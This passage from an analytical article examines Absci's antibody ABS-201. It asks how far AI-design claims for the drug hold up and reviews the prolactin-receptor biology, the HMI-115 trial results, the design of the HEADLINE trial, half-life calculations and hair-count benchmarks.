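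The tasks differed too. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their hit rates are lower than their rivals', partly because they chose sites without known binders and partly because their tests were stricter. They say their rivals mostly designed antibodies for sites where published structures already showed another protein attached, which provides good information about where to bind. The explanation is reasonable, but it comes from a competitor, and the paper reports no laboratory test of the rival systems on Absci's ten targets. Some groups also test nanobodies, small single-chain fragments that are simpler to design than full antibodies.

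Latent-X2's best binder holds its target about 3,400 times as tightly as Origin-1's best, a gap in affinity that different ways of counting can't explain. Harder sites may account for some of it, but many approved antibodies have a K_D of around 1 nM or less, so Absci's de novo designs would usually need a lot of improvement to compete.

RFantibody's low success rate matters less than it might seem, because yeast display makes it fairly cheap to test thousands of designs. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* (2025) describes combining computer design with this method, in which each yeast cell carries a different antibody on its surface and researchers pick out the cells that stick to the target. The software is also free to use.

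In Absci's computer comparison of Origin-1 and RFantibody, about 28 percent of Origin-1's designs passed a threshold on the AbsciBind score, compared with 1.5 percent of RFantibody's. The score is Absci's own, though the company says it did not build its generator to maximise it. Only about 1 percent of Origin-1's designs bound in the laboratory, even after far more selection, so the pass rate on the computer is a poor guide to how many designs will actually bind.

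Newer results are also hard to compare. Mille-Fragoso, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient generation of epitope-targeted de novo antibodies with Germinal*, report binders with nanomolar K_D values after a small number of laboratory tests. By contrast, the main results in *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design* (2026) are computer scores. One score, the share of a known antibody's sequence that the model reproduces, was about 40 percent for the third heavy-chain loop. That figure can't be read as a hit rate, because a loop with a quite different sequence might bind just as well.

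The published figures therefore don't show that Absci has the best design model, and several rivals look stronger on affinity. Lilly already has access to one of these rivals' models through its agreement with Chai Discovery.

### What AI did for ABS-201

AI did not discover that the prolactin receptor was a possible drug target. *Prolactin receptor binding proteins and uses thereof* (Anderson, Chao and colleagues, 2019), a patent belonging to the drug maker AbbVie, had already described antibodies against it. Another patent application, *Anti-prlr Antibodies And Uses Thereof*, has claims dating back to 2013, and Bayer had sold the rights to HMI-115 by 2019. When Absci gave the first participants ABS-201, McClain described "using our AI engine to unlock high-value biological targets like PRLR", according to Absci. Since others had already found the target, "unlock" can only mean making a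 better drug for it.

The claim that Absci used AI to improve the antibody and predict its properties has better support. *ABS-201™ for Androgenetic Alopecia*, Absci's case study of the drug, says that the company used its AI platform to design the antibody and optimised it for affinity, potency, ease of manufacture, a low risk of immune reactions, a long half-life, solubility and stability. These are the usual aims when improving an existing binder, though a team would also pursue them after de novo design. Absci doesn't say which changes its models proposed or how many antibodies it tested.

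A good result on that list also doesn't prove that AI contributed. Half-life, for example, depends largely on the stem of the Y, and drug makers have known for years how to extend it with a few standard changes there. Nirsevimab, an antibody that protects infants from a respiratory virus, has three such changes and a half-life of about 70 days. Absci estimates that ABS-201 will have a half-life of at least 65 days in people. The case study does not describe how Absci achieved this, and Absci may not have needed AI to do it.

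The prediction about immune reactions has had a first, limited test. Some people's immune systems make antibodies against an antibody drug, and these can clear the drug from the blood too soon. Dermatology Times reported that such antibodies had no apparent effect on blood levels of ABS-201 in the groups that received a single dose, though repeated doses are a harder test.

It is unclear whether AI generated the binding region. The case study doesn't identify a starting antibody and never uses the term "de novo", which Absci uses prominently for its TL1A antibody. The missing term suggests that ABS-201 may have begun with an existing binder, but Absci's web pages were written to attract partners and investors, not to document its lab work, and the company may simply have described the two antibodies differently.

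It is also unclear from the dates whether Origin-1 was used to design ABS-201. Quartr's *Absci (ABSI) R&D Day 2024 summary* (2024), an automated digest of a company event, reports that Absci was already preparing ABS-201 for human trials in December 2024. The Origin-1 paper appeared more than a year later. But in January 2026 Absci told investors that Origin-1 "is applied to both clinical and early-stage pipelines", in the words of Quartr's *Absci (ABSI) 44th Annual J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference summary* (2026). This might mean that an early version generated ABS-201, or only that some part of the system helped to score variants of it.

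Outsiders can look for an answer in Absci's patent application on antibodies against the prolactin receptor, which the company filed in December 2025 and the patent office published on July 30, 2026, according to the patent listing *Absci Corporation*. Antibody patents normally include amino-acid sequences, so a specialist could compare Absci's loops with those of older antibodies such as AbbVie's. A close match would suggest that Absci started from an existing antibody, but a poor match would be harder to interpret because Absci could have found its own starting antibody by conventional screening.

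### Is "AI-designed" just a marketing label?

Drug makers were improving antibodies with computers and repeated rounds of laboratory selection long before generative AI. Even with Origin-1, people chose the binding sites and borrowed the frameworks from existing drugs. According to Prosecution Insights, a site that tracks patent applications, a US patent examiner rejected Absci's claims on designing protein variants with machine learning as obvious in light of earlier work, including a system trained on measured binding. Absci can contest the rejection, and the application concerns a general method, not ABS-201.

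The best evidence for calling an antibody "AI-designed" is Origin-1's pair of microscope structures. Researchers traditionally find antibodies by immunising animals, screening large random libraries or taking them from patients, which gives little control over where the antibodies bind. Absci's scientists instead picked a site with no known binder, and a model produced an antibody that bound there in almost exactly the predicted position. RFantibody's developers report similar accuracy. "AI-designed" is a fair description of these antibodies, even though people chose the sites and did the testing.

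Investors and patients can learn very little about ABS-201 from the label "AI-designed". Absci may well have used AI extensively, but it hasn't published the kind of evidence it published for Origin-1. Clinical results will only partly validate the company's technology, though its executives say they will be the key validation, starting with those for ABS-201, according to MarketBeat's *Absci Highlights AI Antibody Platform, Teases ABS-201 Hair-Loss Data and 2026 Milestones*. If ABS-201 regrows hair, that will mainly show that blocking the prolactin receptor works, and a conventionally discovered antibody that blocked it equally well for as long should do the same. A fairer test of the design would be a direct comparison with an older antibody such as HMI-115, to see whether ABS-201 needs fewer injections or works better at the same dose. Even a favorable result would show only that Absci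 had made a better antibody, and crediting AI would also require knowing what the models contributed.

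## Why block the prolactin receptor

Absci argues that prolactin makes hair follicles stop growing too soon, so ABS-201 should keep them growing longer by blocking the prolactin receptor. Experiments on animals and human scalp tissue support this fairly well. Almost all the evidence from patients comes from HMI-115, the older antibody that began at Bayer, and that evidence is stronger for endometriosis than for hair loss.

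### How hair grows and how baldness starts

Hair follicles work in cycles. In the growth phase (anagen), which usually lasts two to six years on the scalp, cells at the base of the follicle divide quickly and push out a hair. In the regression phase (catagen), many of these cells die and the lower part of the follicle shrinks over two or three weeks. The follicle then rests for about three months (telogen), the old hair falls out, and a new growth phase begins.

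The dermal papilla, a cluster of cells at the base of the hair follicle, controls the follicle's growth. In pattern hair loss, testosterone and its more potent derivative, dihydrotestosterone (DHT), act on the papilla. It loses cells and the growth phases get shorter, so each cycle tends to produce a finer hair than the last. Dermatologists call the thick hairs terminal and the fine, barely visible ones vellus. Any drug that regrows hair depends on the survival of shrunken follicles, many of which last for years.

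Finasteride works by lowering DHT. An antibody can't easily block the same pathway, because the androgen receptor is inside cells, where antibodies hardly reach. *Recent approaches of antibody therapeutics in androgenetic alopecia* (Jin, Kim and Sung, 2024), a peer-reviewed review, discusses only four targets that researchers have tried to reach with antibodies in pattern hair loss. The prolactin receptor is one, and in 2024 it was the only one in a Phase 2 trial.

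### What prolactin does to a follicle

The link between prolactin and hair was first found in sheep. In the mouflon, a wild sheep, prolactin in the blood rises from winter to summer, and the animal then moults and grows a winter coat, according to *Prolactin*, a review of the hormone's role in the skin. The same review reports that mice without the prolactin receptor have longer, coarser hair, and that prolactin delays the hair growth phase in normal mice.

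Human scalp follicles have the prolactin receptor and also make prolactin themselves. When researchers added 400 nanograms of prolactin per millilitre to follicles in a dish, the hairs grew more slowly and the follicles entered regression early, as Jin and colleagues recount. That dose is far above blood levels outside pregnancy and breastfeeding, which are normally below about 25 nanograms per millilitre, although levels inside a follicle could be different.

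Other findings complicate the case for blocking the receptor. Jin and colleagues cite a report that moderately raised prolactin may contribute little to diffuse hair loss, and another suggesting that its effects differ between men and women or between parts of the scalp. In goats, the same concentration that slowed human follicles made growing cashmere follicles grow more, according to *Effect of inhibiting prolactin secretion on secondary hair follicle development*. But that paper also describes experiments in which lowering prolactin increased cashmere production, and concludes that high prolactin activates resting follicles and inhibits growing ones. If human follicles behaved this way, ABS-201 might prolong the growth of existing hairs while delaying regrowth from resting follicles.

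Another objection is that doctors already have pills that lower prolactin, such as cabergoline and bromocriptine, and these have not become baldness treatments. According to a passage quoted in *Bayer Prolactin Receptor Antibody For Male And Female Pattern Hair Loss*, a thread on a hair-loss forum, the pills only stop the pituitary gland from releasing prolactin, while other tissues go on making their own. An antibody that blocks the receptor would work wherever the prolactin came from. This explanation is plausible, but the pills would also do nothing for baldness if prolactin had little effect on it.

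For ABS-201 to work, each link in the following chain has to hold.

| Link | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|
| Follicles carry the prolactin receptor | Mice, monkeys, human scalp tissue |
| ABS-201 blocks the receptor's signal in follicles | Human scalp tissue |
| Blocking it keeps follicle cells dividing and delays regression | Human scalp tissue, after adding prolactin |
| Blocking it makes hair grow back | Shaved mice, balding monkeys |
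| Blocking it makes hair grow back in people with hair loss | 12 men on HMI-115, with no placebo group |

### Tests in mice, monkeys and scalp tissue

Jin and colleagues reported that an early antibody against the receptor made hair regrow in female mice. Absci later ran a similar test with ABS-201. The company shaved mice, assigned them at random to treatment groups balanced for skin colour and body weight, and scored the regrowth twice a week. Absci says on its website that mice on ABS-201 had a full coat after 22 days, while mice treated with 5 percent minoxidil, a standard strength for people, had regrown about a third of theirs.

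The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a shaved mouse has healthy follicles that would have grown a new coat anyway. The test mainly measures how soon regrowth starts, and can't show whether the drug rescues follicles that androgens have shrunk over many years.

Stump-tailed macaques are a much better model, since both sexes lose scalp hair with age, much as people do. Bayer's antibody nearly doubled the number of terminal hairs in aged macaques after six months, even in areas that had been completely bald, according to a company announcement quoted in the blog post *the prolactin receptor and hair* (2019). This is probably the most encouraging result in the field.

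Bayer's patent application, *Prolactin Receptor Antibody for Male and Female Pattern Hair Loss*, adds that the share of thick hair was still rising at six months. It presents this as better than minoxidil, whose effect in macaques levelled off after about 12 weeks and then declined. But the two drugs were not tested in the same experiment. The minoxidil figures come from a study published in 1992, which weighed the hair instead of measuring the share of thick hairs.

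Absci's most relevant work tested ABS-201 on human scalp tissue kept alive in the laboratory. Dermatology Times' *Interim Trial Results and Preclinical Data Highlight Potential of ABS-201* (2026) describes the results, which Chéret, Gherardini, Kothari and colleagues presented in a poster at a dermatology meeting in July. Prolactin normally activates STAT5, a protein that carries the receptor's signal into the cell and switches genes on, and ABS-201 blocked this activation. In the treated tissue, fewer follicles shifted towards regression, and more cells in the hair-producing part divided and fewer died. The antibody also protected stem cells in the bulge, the part from which the follicle rebuilds itself, and restored growth signals such as IGF-1.

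Much of this work tested whether ABS-201 could undo the effects of prolactin that the researchers had added. It could, which is good evidence that the antibody blocks the receptor in human tissue, but weaker evidence that prolactin helps cause baldness. The titles of two other conference presentations listed by Absci make stronger claims, and one reports that ABS-201 promotes hair growth in "androgen-sensitive" male scalp. In December 2025 the company also said the antibody might turn vellus hairs back into terminal ones, according to Public Technologies' *Absci Unveils AI-Designed Antibody That Stimulates Human Hair Growth* (2025), a machine-written news brief. But scalp tissue usually survives for only days or weeks in a dish, and a shrunken follicle would probably need months to recover.

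None of the ABS-201 hair data described here comes from a peer-reviewed paper. The mouse results are on Absci's website, and the scalp results were in posters, talks and investor slides. Conference organisers screen submissions, but much less thoroughly than journals do. The macaque results come from Bayer's patent application and an announcement by Bayer's partner. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new but don't assess how well the experiment was run. Peer-reviewed research supports the general biology, including that human follicles have the receptor and that added prolactin affects them.

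### HMI-115 in hair loss

Bayer developed HMI-115 under the name BAY-1158061. Hope Medicine, based in Shanghai, says its 2019 deal with Bayer gave it an exclusive worldwide licence to the drug. The company has since tested HMI-115 in both conditions that Absci is pursuing.

The first hair trial enrolled 16 people in Australia for 24 weeks. It was open label, so everyone knew they were getting the drug, according to its registry entry, Hope Medicine's *To Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability and Efficacy in Male and Female*. The 12 men gained an average of 14 non-vellus hairs per square centimetre, a statistically significant change from the start of the trial, according to a company announcement copied into another forum thread, *HMI-115 PRLR antibody*. Rodney Sinclair, the dermatologist who led the trial, now advises Absci on ABS-201.

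The Australian trial of HMI-115 had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the 14-hair gain came from the drug. In a 2026 trial of a minoxidil pill, men on placebo gained 7.3 hairs per square centimetre in six months, according to Dermatology Times' *Phase 2/3 Trial of Extended-Release Oral Minoxidil Shows Robust Hair Growth Outcomes* (2026). If the men in Australia would have gained as much without treatment, HMI-115 added about seven hairs. The minoxidil pill added 23 to 26 over placebo, depending on the dose. Comparing separate trials is crude, especially when one has only 12 men, but it suggests that the HMI-115 result is no reason for great excitement.

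Hope Medicine then ran the trial that could have settled the question. It planned to enroll 180 people, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *HopeMed advances its androgenetic alopecia treatment to Phase II trials*, but the registry lists 192 men at a hospital in Beijing. Syfrah (2023), a site that copies trial registrations, gives the design. The men received placebo or one of three regimens: 120 mg every four weeks, 240 mg every four weeks or 240 mg every two weeks. Treatment lasted 24 weeks, and the researchers kept checking hair until week 36. The main measure was the change in non-vellus hair count.

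The trial finished in November 2024. Its registry entry, last updated seven months later, lists no results, and Hope Medicine omitted the trial from a November 2025 press release summarizing the drug's progress. Companies tend to announce good results quickly, as Hope Medicine did with its endometriosis trial, so the silence is a bad sign for the hair program, though not proof of failure. The company may have had only enough money for one large program, or it may have decided that few people would accept an injection every two weeks for their hair.

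### Why prolactin might matter in endometriosis

Absci expects the same antibody to treat both the pain of endometriosis and the growth of its lesions, which are patches of misplaced tissue. The womb lining of women with the disease makes too much prolactin, according to Absci's *ABS-201™ for Endometriosis*. The hormone is supposed to promote growth within the lesions and make nearby pain-sensing nerves more sensitive. Blocking the receptor might therefore ease pain fairly soon and slow the disease over a longer time.

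Absci's page cites studies in which blocking the receptor reduced pain after surgery in female mice and prevented endometriosis interna, a related condition in which the womb's lining grows into its muscle. In 2026 a conference accepted the company's abstract on a closer model of endometriosis, the homologous transplant model. Researchers take womb tissue from one mouse and place it in the abdomen of another, where it forms lesions. According to the abstract's title, an antibody against the prolactin receptor relieved both pain and inflammation in these mice. Unlike the titles of Absci's hair presentations, this one doesn't name ABS-201, so the mice may have received a different antibody.

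Existing drugs mostly work by lowering oestrogen or stopping ovulation. Besides the bone loss and menopause-like effects that Somaratne described, women can't conceive while taking them, according to Femtech Insider's *Hope Medicine Doses First Patient in Phase III Trial* (2026). These drawbacks matter because the disease can last from adolescence to menopause and often affects women who want children. A drug that didn't alter sex hormones could be useful even if it relieved pain no better than existing drugs, because women might be able to take it for longer.

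### HMI-115 in endometriosis

HMI-115 has much better human evidence in endometriosis. In a double-blind Phase 2 trial, nurses injected women with 60, 120 or 240 mg of the drug, or placebo, every two weeks for 12 weeks. The results appeared in a peer-reviewed Lancet journal. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *HMI-115 shows promising pain relief in endometriosis patients* (2025), 34 of the 142 participants did not have endometriosis and entered only an exploratory analysis, leaving 108 women with the condition. The table combines figures from that article and Hope Medicine's press release, *HMI-115 demonstrates statistically significant improvement of endometriosis-related pain* (2025).

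| Group | Women | Change in period-pain score (points) | Average percentage change | Women with any adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 30 | −2.31 | −18.6% | 37% |
| 60 mg | 27 | −2.57 | −27.4% | 56% |
| 120 mg | 27 | −3.29 | −34.7% | 59% |
| 240 mg | 24 | −3.26 | −41.6% | 75% |

Only the 240 mg dose of HMI-115 reduced period pain by a statistically significant amount compared with placebo, according to Medznat's *High-dose HMI-115 offers measurable pain relief for women with endometriosis*. Pelvic pain between periods also fell, and the improvement lasted through 12 weeks of follow-up without treatment. Women on the drug also used fewer painkillers.

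The company's headline percentages make the drug look better than the point scores do. The highest dose beat placebo by 0.95 points on a type of scale that normally runs from 0 to 10, and the 120 mg dose did just as well, whereas the percentages rise with the dose. The percentages also can't be direct conversions of the points, because a fall of 2.31 points would be 18.6 percent only if women on placebo had started at about 12, above the top of the scale. They are presumably averages of each woman's percentage change, and a few women who start with mild pain and get worse can greatly lower such an average.

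HMI-115 probably relieves pain, but the trial was too small to show precisely how much. It also had more side effects than placebo, mostly injection-site itching and rash, dizziness, nausea, colds and headaches. The one serious event was a breast nodule in the 240 mg group, which the investigators judged unrelated to the drug. Since prolactin acts on the breast, larger trials should watch for more nodules.

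Hope Medicine gave HMI-115 to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in March 2026. The company plans to enroll 540 women in China and compare doses of 120 mg and 240 mg with placebo for 24 weeks, then give everyone the drug for another 28 weeks, according to Syfrah (2026). The main results are due in 2028. The FDA has granted HMI-115 Fast Track status, which gives a company more frequent contact with the agency, and China's regulator has given the drug a similar designation.

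### What HMI-115 means for ABS-201

Absci treats the endometriosis results as support for its own drug, which seems fair because both antibodies block the same receptor. Success with one raises the odds for the other. By the same logic, if HMI-115 did fail in the Beijing hair-loss trial, Absci would need a reason to expect ABS-201 to do better.

ABS-201 lasts longer in the body than HMI-115, which is the clearest difference between them. HMI-115 has a half-life of 9 to 16 days, according to *BAY-1158061*, an encyclopedia article, while an early estimate for ABS-201 is at least 65 days. In monkeys given the same intravenous dose of each drug, ABS-201's half-life was three times as long. A six-month course of ABS-201 might therefore take two or three injections, compared with 12 on the most frequent HMI-115 schedule. Because the treatment is cosmetic, the number of injections could decide whether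 people use it at all.

Convenience won't make ABS-201 grow more hair, but the drug could still do better than HMI-115 if HMI-115 left too many receptors free between injections. Absci chose trial doses predicted to keep at least 90 percent of receptors occupied. If HMI-115 already blocked nearly all the receptors and hair still didn't grow, ABS-201 would very likely fail too, however well Absci designed it. Detailed results from Beijing, particularly a comparison of the three regimens, would do much to show which is the case.

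A drawback of the long half-life is that women may have to wait longer after treatment before becoming pregnant. Women in Hope Medicine's Phase 3 trial must avoid pregnancy for 12 weeks after their last injection. That is about five half-lives of HMI-115 at the upper estimate, after which about 3 percent of the drug remains. For ABS-201, five half-lives would take almost 11 months. Such a wait would weaken one of the best arguments for using the drug in endometriosis, that it might suit women who hope to conceive.

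### What could go wrong

The most predictable problem is interference with breastfeeding. Prolactin drives milk production, so blocking its receptor should reduce or stop a woman's milk supply. Hope Medicine's Phase 3 trial excludes women who are pregnant, breastfeeding or less than six months past childbirth. A warning on the label could deal with most of this risk, but a woman taking ABS-201 might need to plan for it before becoming pregnant.

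Fertility is harder to judge. Female mice bred without the receptor are infertile. Absci cites three human genetic studies, which it says found no effect on fertility, breast development or periods in women with reduced prolactin signalling, and no reports of erectile dysfunction in men. The studies are less reassuring than that summary. In one, three sisters had a faulty copy of the receptor gene; two had infrequent periods and one was infertile. In another, a woman produced no milk after giving birth. These are very few people, and the gene may not explain every symptom, but the studies don't justify Absci's use of "strongly indicate" about safety.

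HMI-115's trial is more reassuring about periods and hormones. Hope Medicine (2024) announced an interim analysis in which most women reported normal periods and key sex hormones stayed stable. The trial couldn't test fertility, because participants had to use non-hormonal contraception.

Mice without the receptor also form less bone. Bone density didn't change noticeably over 12 weeks in the women on HMI-115, but bone changes slowly. The year-long Phase 3 trial should provide better evidence.

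Prolactin also affects the immune system, possibly by increasing inflammation overall, according to *Tumour Necrosis Factor Alpha, Interferon Gamma and Substance P Are Novel Modulators*, a study of human skin. Blocking prolactin might calm harmful inflammation or weaken a useful response, but nobody has treated enough people to know. Absci seems to expect some effect, since it is developing another antibody against the same receptor, ABS-202, for an undisclosed immune or inflammatory disease.

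The brain also has prolactin receptors, which play a part in parental behaviour, responses to stress and the control of prolactin itself. Somaratne argues for an injection over a pill partly because an antibody stays largely out of the brain, and he is right that it does. Typically only about a thousandth of the amount in the blood gets in. This is an advantage for a hair treatment, particularly as some men avoid finasteride for fear of its sexual and psychological side effects.

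But staying out of the brain may also create a problem. People with faulty prolactin receptors have high prolactin in their blood, apparently because the body makes more when the signal is weak. If ABS-201 had the same effect, the extra prolactin could enter the brain, where the receptors would still be working. There, high prolactin can suppress the hormones that control ovulation and testosterone. The genetic studies can't rule this out, because an inherited fault also affects receptors in the brain. Sex hormones stayed stable in the HMI-115 trial, which suggests that this isn't a serious problem over 12 weeks, but ABS-201 would stay in the body for much longer.

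## What the human trial has shown so far

Absci has not yet published any evidence that ABS-201 grows hair on people. On November 12, 2026, the company said it would report in December on hair counts after 13 weeks of treatment, and in early 2027 on counts after 26 weeks (Ryder, 2026, *Absci (NASDAQ:ABSI) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results*). By December 5 it had released neither. The only detailed human results so far cover side effects and how long the drug stays in the blood, in 32 healthy volunteers who each got one dose of the drug or a placebo.

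### The design of HEADLINE

HEADLINE started on December 3, 2025 and should finish in July 2028, according to Tundra Space's *Study of ABS-201 Evaluating Single and Multiple Ascending Doses in Healthy Adults*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. It is randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled, and may enroll up to 227 people aged 18 to 65. Another copy, *ABS-201 for improving hair growth in healthy adults*, lists two clinics in Melbourne, one in Sydney and one in Brisbane.

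One of the Melbourne clinics is Sinclair Dermatology. Rodney Sinclair, who led the Australian trial of HMI-115 and now advises Absci, is HEADLINE's principal investigator, according to Absci (2025). Investigators often have ties to the company whose drug they test, and blinding is the main protection against bias.

In the first part, healthy volunteers in four groups of eight each had one infusion into a vein. Absci assigns three people to the drug for every one on placebo, so six people in each group got ABS-201 and two got placebo. The doses of ABS-201 were 150, 450, 900 and 1,800 mg.

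Only the second part of the trial can show whether the drug grows hair. People with pattern hair loss get repeated under-the-skin injections of either placebo or 300, 600 or 1,200 mg of the drug. If the trial enrolls its maximum of 227 people, 195 will be in this part, with about 146 on the drug and 49 on placebo. Each dose would have about 49 people if the three groups are equal. The final numbers could be smaller, because Absci set the maximum when it was still considering up to six single-dose groups and four repeated-dose groups.

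The men must have moderate balding that includes the crown. The women must be past menopause, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study of ABS-201 Evaluating Single and Multiple Ascending Doses in Healthy Adults*. The hair-loss groups therefore can't show whether repeated doses affect periods or fertility. The trial also excludes anyone with a history of postpartum depression or mood instability around menopause. This exclusion probably makes the trial safer, but HEADLINE will provide little evidence about the drug's effect on mood in the women most at risk.

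Other rules keep earlier treatments from distorting the hair counts. For example, anyone who has taken finasteride must have stopped at least six months before joining, because men who stopped more recently might lose hair during the trial, which could hide a benefit from ABS-201. People who have taken a GLP-1 drug in the past three months can't join. The registry doesn't include a reason, but rapid weight loss can cause temporary shedding, and the later regrowth could look like an effect of ABS-201.

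The primary measures are safety and tolerability. Hair growth is a secondary measure, but Absci says the repeated-dose part is "powered" to show proof of concept, meaning that it has enough people to detect an effect of a certain size. A rough estimate of that size assumes that Absci compares 49 people on one dose with 49 on placebo, and that changes in hair count vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 hairs per square centimetre, which is a guess. The trial would then have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 11 hairs per square centimetre, but only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a difference of seven, which is roughly what HMI-115 may have added in men. On these assumptions, HEADLINE looks big enough to detect a good hair-loss drug but could easily miss a weak one.

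### The June results

Absci published its first results from the single-dose groups on June 24, using data up to June 8. An adverse event is any medical problem that appears after treatment, whatever the cause.

| ABS-201 dose (or placebo) | People | With any adverse event | With an event judged related to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mg | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 450 mg | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 900 mg | 8 | 4 | 2 |
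| 1,800 mg | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Headache was the most common adverse event and affected four people. One headache was moderate, and all the other events were mild. None was serious.

Because these are blinded aggregate data, they don't show whether the five people whose events the investigators judged related to treatment were on ABS-201 or placebo. If all five were on placebo, the rate would be zero on ABS-201 and five out of eight on placebo. If all five were on the drug, it would be 21 percent on ABS-201 and zero on placebo. The investigators' judgement doesn't settle this, since they didn't know who had received what.

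The pooled numbers are mildly reassuring. Only two people in the 1,800 mg group had any adverse event, so at least four of the six who got that dose had none. When a drug causes adverse events, they often become more common as the dose rises, but that didn't happen here. However, only 24 people had received ABS-201, and a serious side effect that strikes 12 percent of users would have about a 1 in 20 chance of not appearing in a group that small.

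The follow-up was also short. Absci announced on May 7 that it had dosed all four groups, so some people on the highest dose may have had little more than a month of follow-up by the cutoff date. Harm to bone would take longer to appear. Absci released no prolactin or sex-hormone levels in June, though these would help show whether the body responds to the blockade by making more prolactin. It reported no hair measurements for these volunteers, so the announcement provides no evidence that the drug works. In November the company said blinded data still showed good tolerability, as Ryder reported.

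### What a 65-day half-life allows

The most useful finding from June is the half-life, which Absci estimates at 65 days or more. If the half-life stays constant, at least (1/2)^(t/65) of a dose remains after t days, which is about 14 percent after 26 weeks (182 days). The table compares this with HMI-115, using the upper estimate of its half-life, 16 days.

| Time since injection | ABS-201 left | HMI-115 left |
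|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 55% | 9% |
| 12 weeks | 41% | 3% |
| 26 weeks | 14% | less than 0.1% |

This is why two or three injections might be enough for six months. After injections at the start, week 8 and week 16, the body would still contain 14 percent of the first dose, 26 percent of the second and 47 percent of the third at week 26, or about 88 percent of one full dose in total. With only two injections, 12 weeks apart, it would contain about half a dose.

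Whether that is enough depends on how many receptors the remaining drug can occupy. Absci wants to keep occupancy above 90 percent. By the binding formula C / (C + K_D), 90 percent occupancy takes a drug concentration of nine times K_D, while 60 to 70 percent takes only about 1.5 to 2.3 times K_D. On the August call (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*), McClain said that Absci had modelled HMI-115's occupancy at 60 to 70 percent even with 240 mg every two weeks, and argued that this was why it had not worked well enough. He may be right, but the explanation suits Absci and comes from a model, so HEADLINE will be a better test.

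The half-life estimate could still change. Absci cited follow-up to day 56 in the lower-dose groups, when more than half the drug would remain at a half-life of 65 days. If those were the latest measurements, the estimate is partly an extrapolation. Antibodies against receptors also often disappear faster once their level is low, because cells take in the receptor and the antibody together, so the last 14 percent might clear sooner than the formula predicts.

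Because ABS-201 clears slowly, a side effect could last for months, even if it were the kind that goes away once the drug is gone. A person who reacts badly to a pill can usually just stop taking it, but more than half a dose of ABS-201 would still be in the body eight weeks later, and doctors have no simple way to remove an antibody.

HEADLINE is unlikely to show whether taking ABS-201 before pregnancy would reduce a woman's milk supply, since all participants must agree to avoid pregnancy. If a woman conceived on the day of an injection, about 22 percent of that dose would remain in her body after 20 weeks and about 6 percent at birth. Nobody knows whether 6 percent would be enough to reduce her milk supply. The drug could also reach the fetus, because ABS-201 is an IgG1 antibody, according to Tundra Space, and the placenta carries antibodies of this type into the fetus's blood, mostly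 in the second half of pregnancy.

### How researchers count hairs

In a typical hair-loss trial, researchers choose a patch of thinning scalp, often about a square centimetre, and mark it with a tiny tattoo so they can find it again. They clip the hair there to about a millimetre and take a magnified photograph. Software or a trained reader then counts the hairs and measures their width. The researchers repeat this at later visits and compare the results with those from the first photograph.

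HEADLINE uses the same general method. Participants with hair loss must let staff clip the target area, keep their hair at about the same length for each visit and avoid products that colour the scalp, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Besides counting hairs at 13 and 26 weeks, Absci will measure their width and darkness and ask participants what they think of the results. Thick, dark hairs cover the scalp better. They are also easier to see in a photograph, so a drug that only darkened faint hairs could raise the count without growing new ones.

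The count also depends on which hairs are included. Many trials count only non-vellus hairs, often defined as those at least 0.03 mm wide. This count rises when existing vellus hairs thicken to that width, even if the total number of hairs stays the same. New vellus hairs increase the total, but a person looking in the mirror would probably not notice them.

On the August call, Absci's executives described their hair count in two ways. Somaratne said it would be of terminal hairs in the target area, while Jonasson said the company had talked about total hair count. McClain was enthusiastic about seeing any hair, even vellus, from follicles that had been dormant for years. New vellus hairs would be scientifically interesting, but few people would pay for them. A gain of 30 hairs would mean much less if it included vellus hairs.

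### Why 13 weeks is early

Thirteen weeks is a short time to assess a drug meant to work by prolonging hair growth. A follicle that stops growing usually keeps its old hair until near the end of the resting phase, about 15 weeks later.

If ABS-201 keeps a follicle growing that would otherwise have stopped on the first day of treatment, hair counts would start to show the difference at around week 15. At week 13, that hair would probably still have been in the scalp without the drug, so researchers would have counted it either way. Any gain before week 15 would have to come mostly from resting follicles that start growing sooner or from fine hairs that thicken.

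Minoxidil can work faster because it pushes resting follicles into growth. In a small trial of a 5 mg minoxidil pill, published in 2020, 30 men gained an average of 26 hairs per square centimetre by week 12 and 35 by week 24. The trial had no placebo group, but it suggests that a drug acting on resting follicles can show most of its six-month effect by three months.

Somaratne said Absci is looking for a "directionally positive signal" at 13 weeks. According to Ryder, management also said the interim results won't change the trial. The biology makes this a reasonable way to treat an early result, but the standard is very easy to meet. Absci could present a gain of three hairs as a sign that the drug has begun to work, and no gain as a sign that it needs more time. A large difference from placebo would be good evidence for ABS-201, but a small difference or none would be only weak evidence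 against it.

The first results may also leave out many participants. Absci was still enrolling people in August, and anyone who started after early September could not have reached week 13 by early December. Trials of this kind normally start with the lowest dose, so the interim data may cover the fewest people at the highest dose. The data may also include few women, since McClain suggested on the August call that the group of women had not started yet.

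### What would count as success

Jonasson said that a gain of 30 to 35 hairs per square centimetre at 26 weeks would make ABS-201 a "home run product", and that this was roughly on par with high-dose oral minoxidil. Absci based the range on advice from specialists and a consumer survey that described a hypothetical product, so it reflects what might sell and doesn't predict how well the drug will work. Jonasson added that a weaker result would still open a market worth billions of dollars, but he didn't say what result would be too weak.

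Trials of existing treatments provide a better standard. Veradermics is the company developing the extended-release minoxidil pill whose results Dermatology Times reported in 2026.

| Treatment in men | Length of trial | Hairs per cm² gained over placebo | Change on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finasteride pill, 1 mg | 1 year | 21 | Lost hair |
| Minoxidil 5% solution | 48 weeks | 15 | +4 |
| Veradermics' minoxidil pill | 6 months | 23–26 | +7 |

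The finasteride figure comes from two trials with 1,553 men, published together in 1998. After a year, men on finasteride had 107 more hairs than men on placebo in a circle an inch across (5.1 square centimetres), or 21 more per square centimetre. After two years the difference was 27 hairs per square centimetre, partly because the men on placebo kept losing hair. The figure for minoxidil solution comes from a trial with 393 men, published in 2002.

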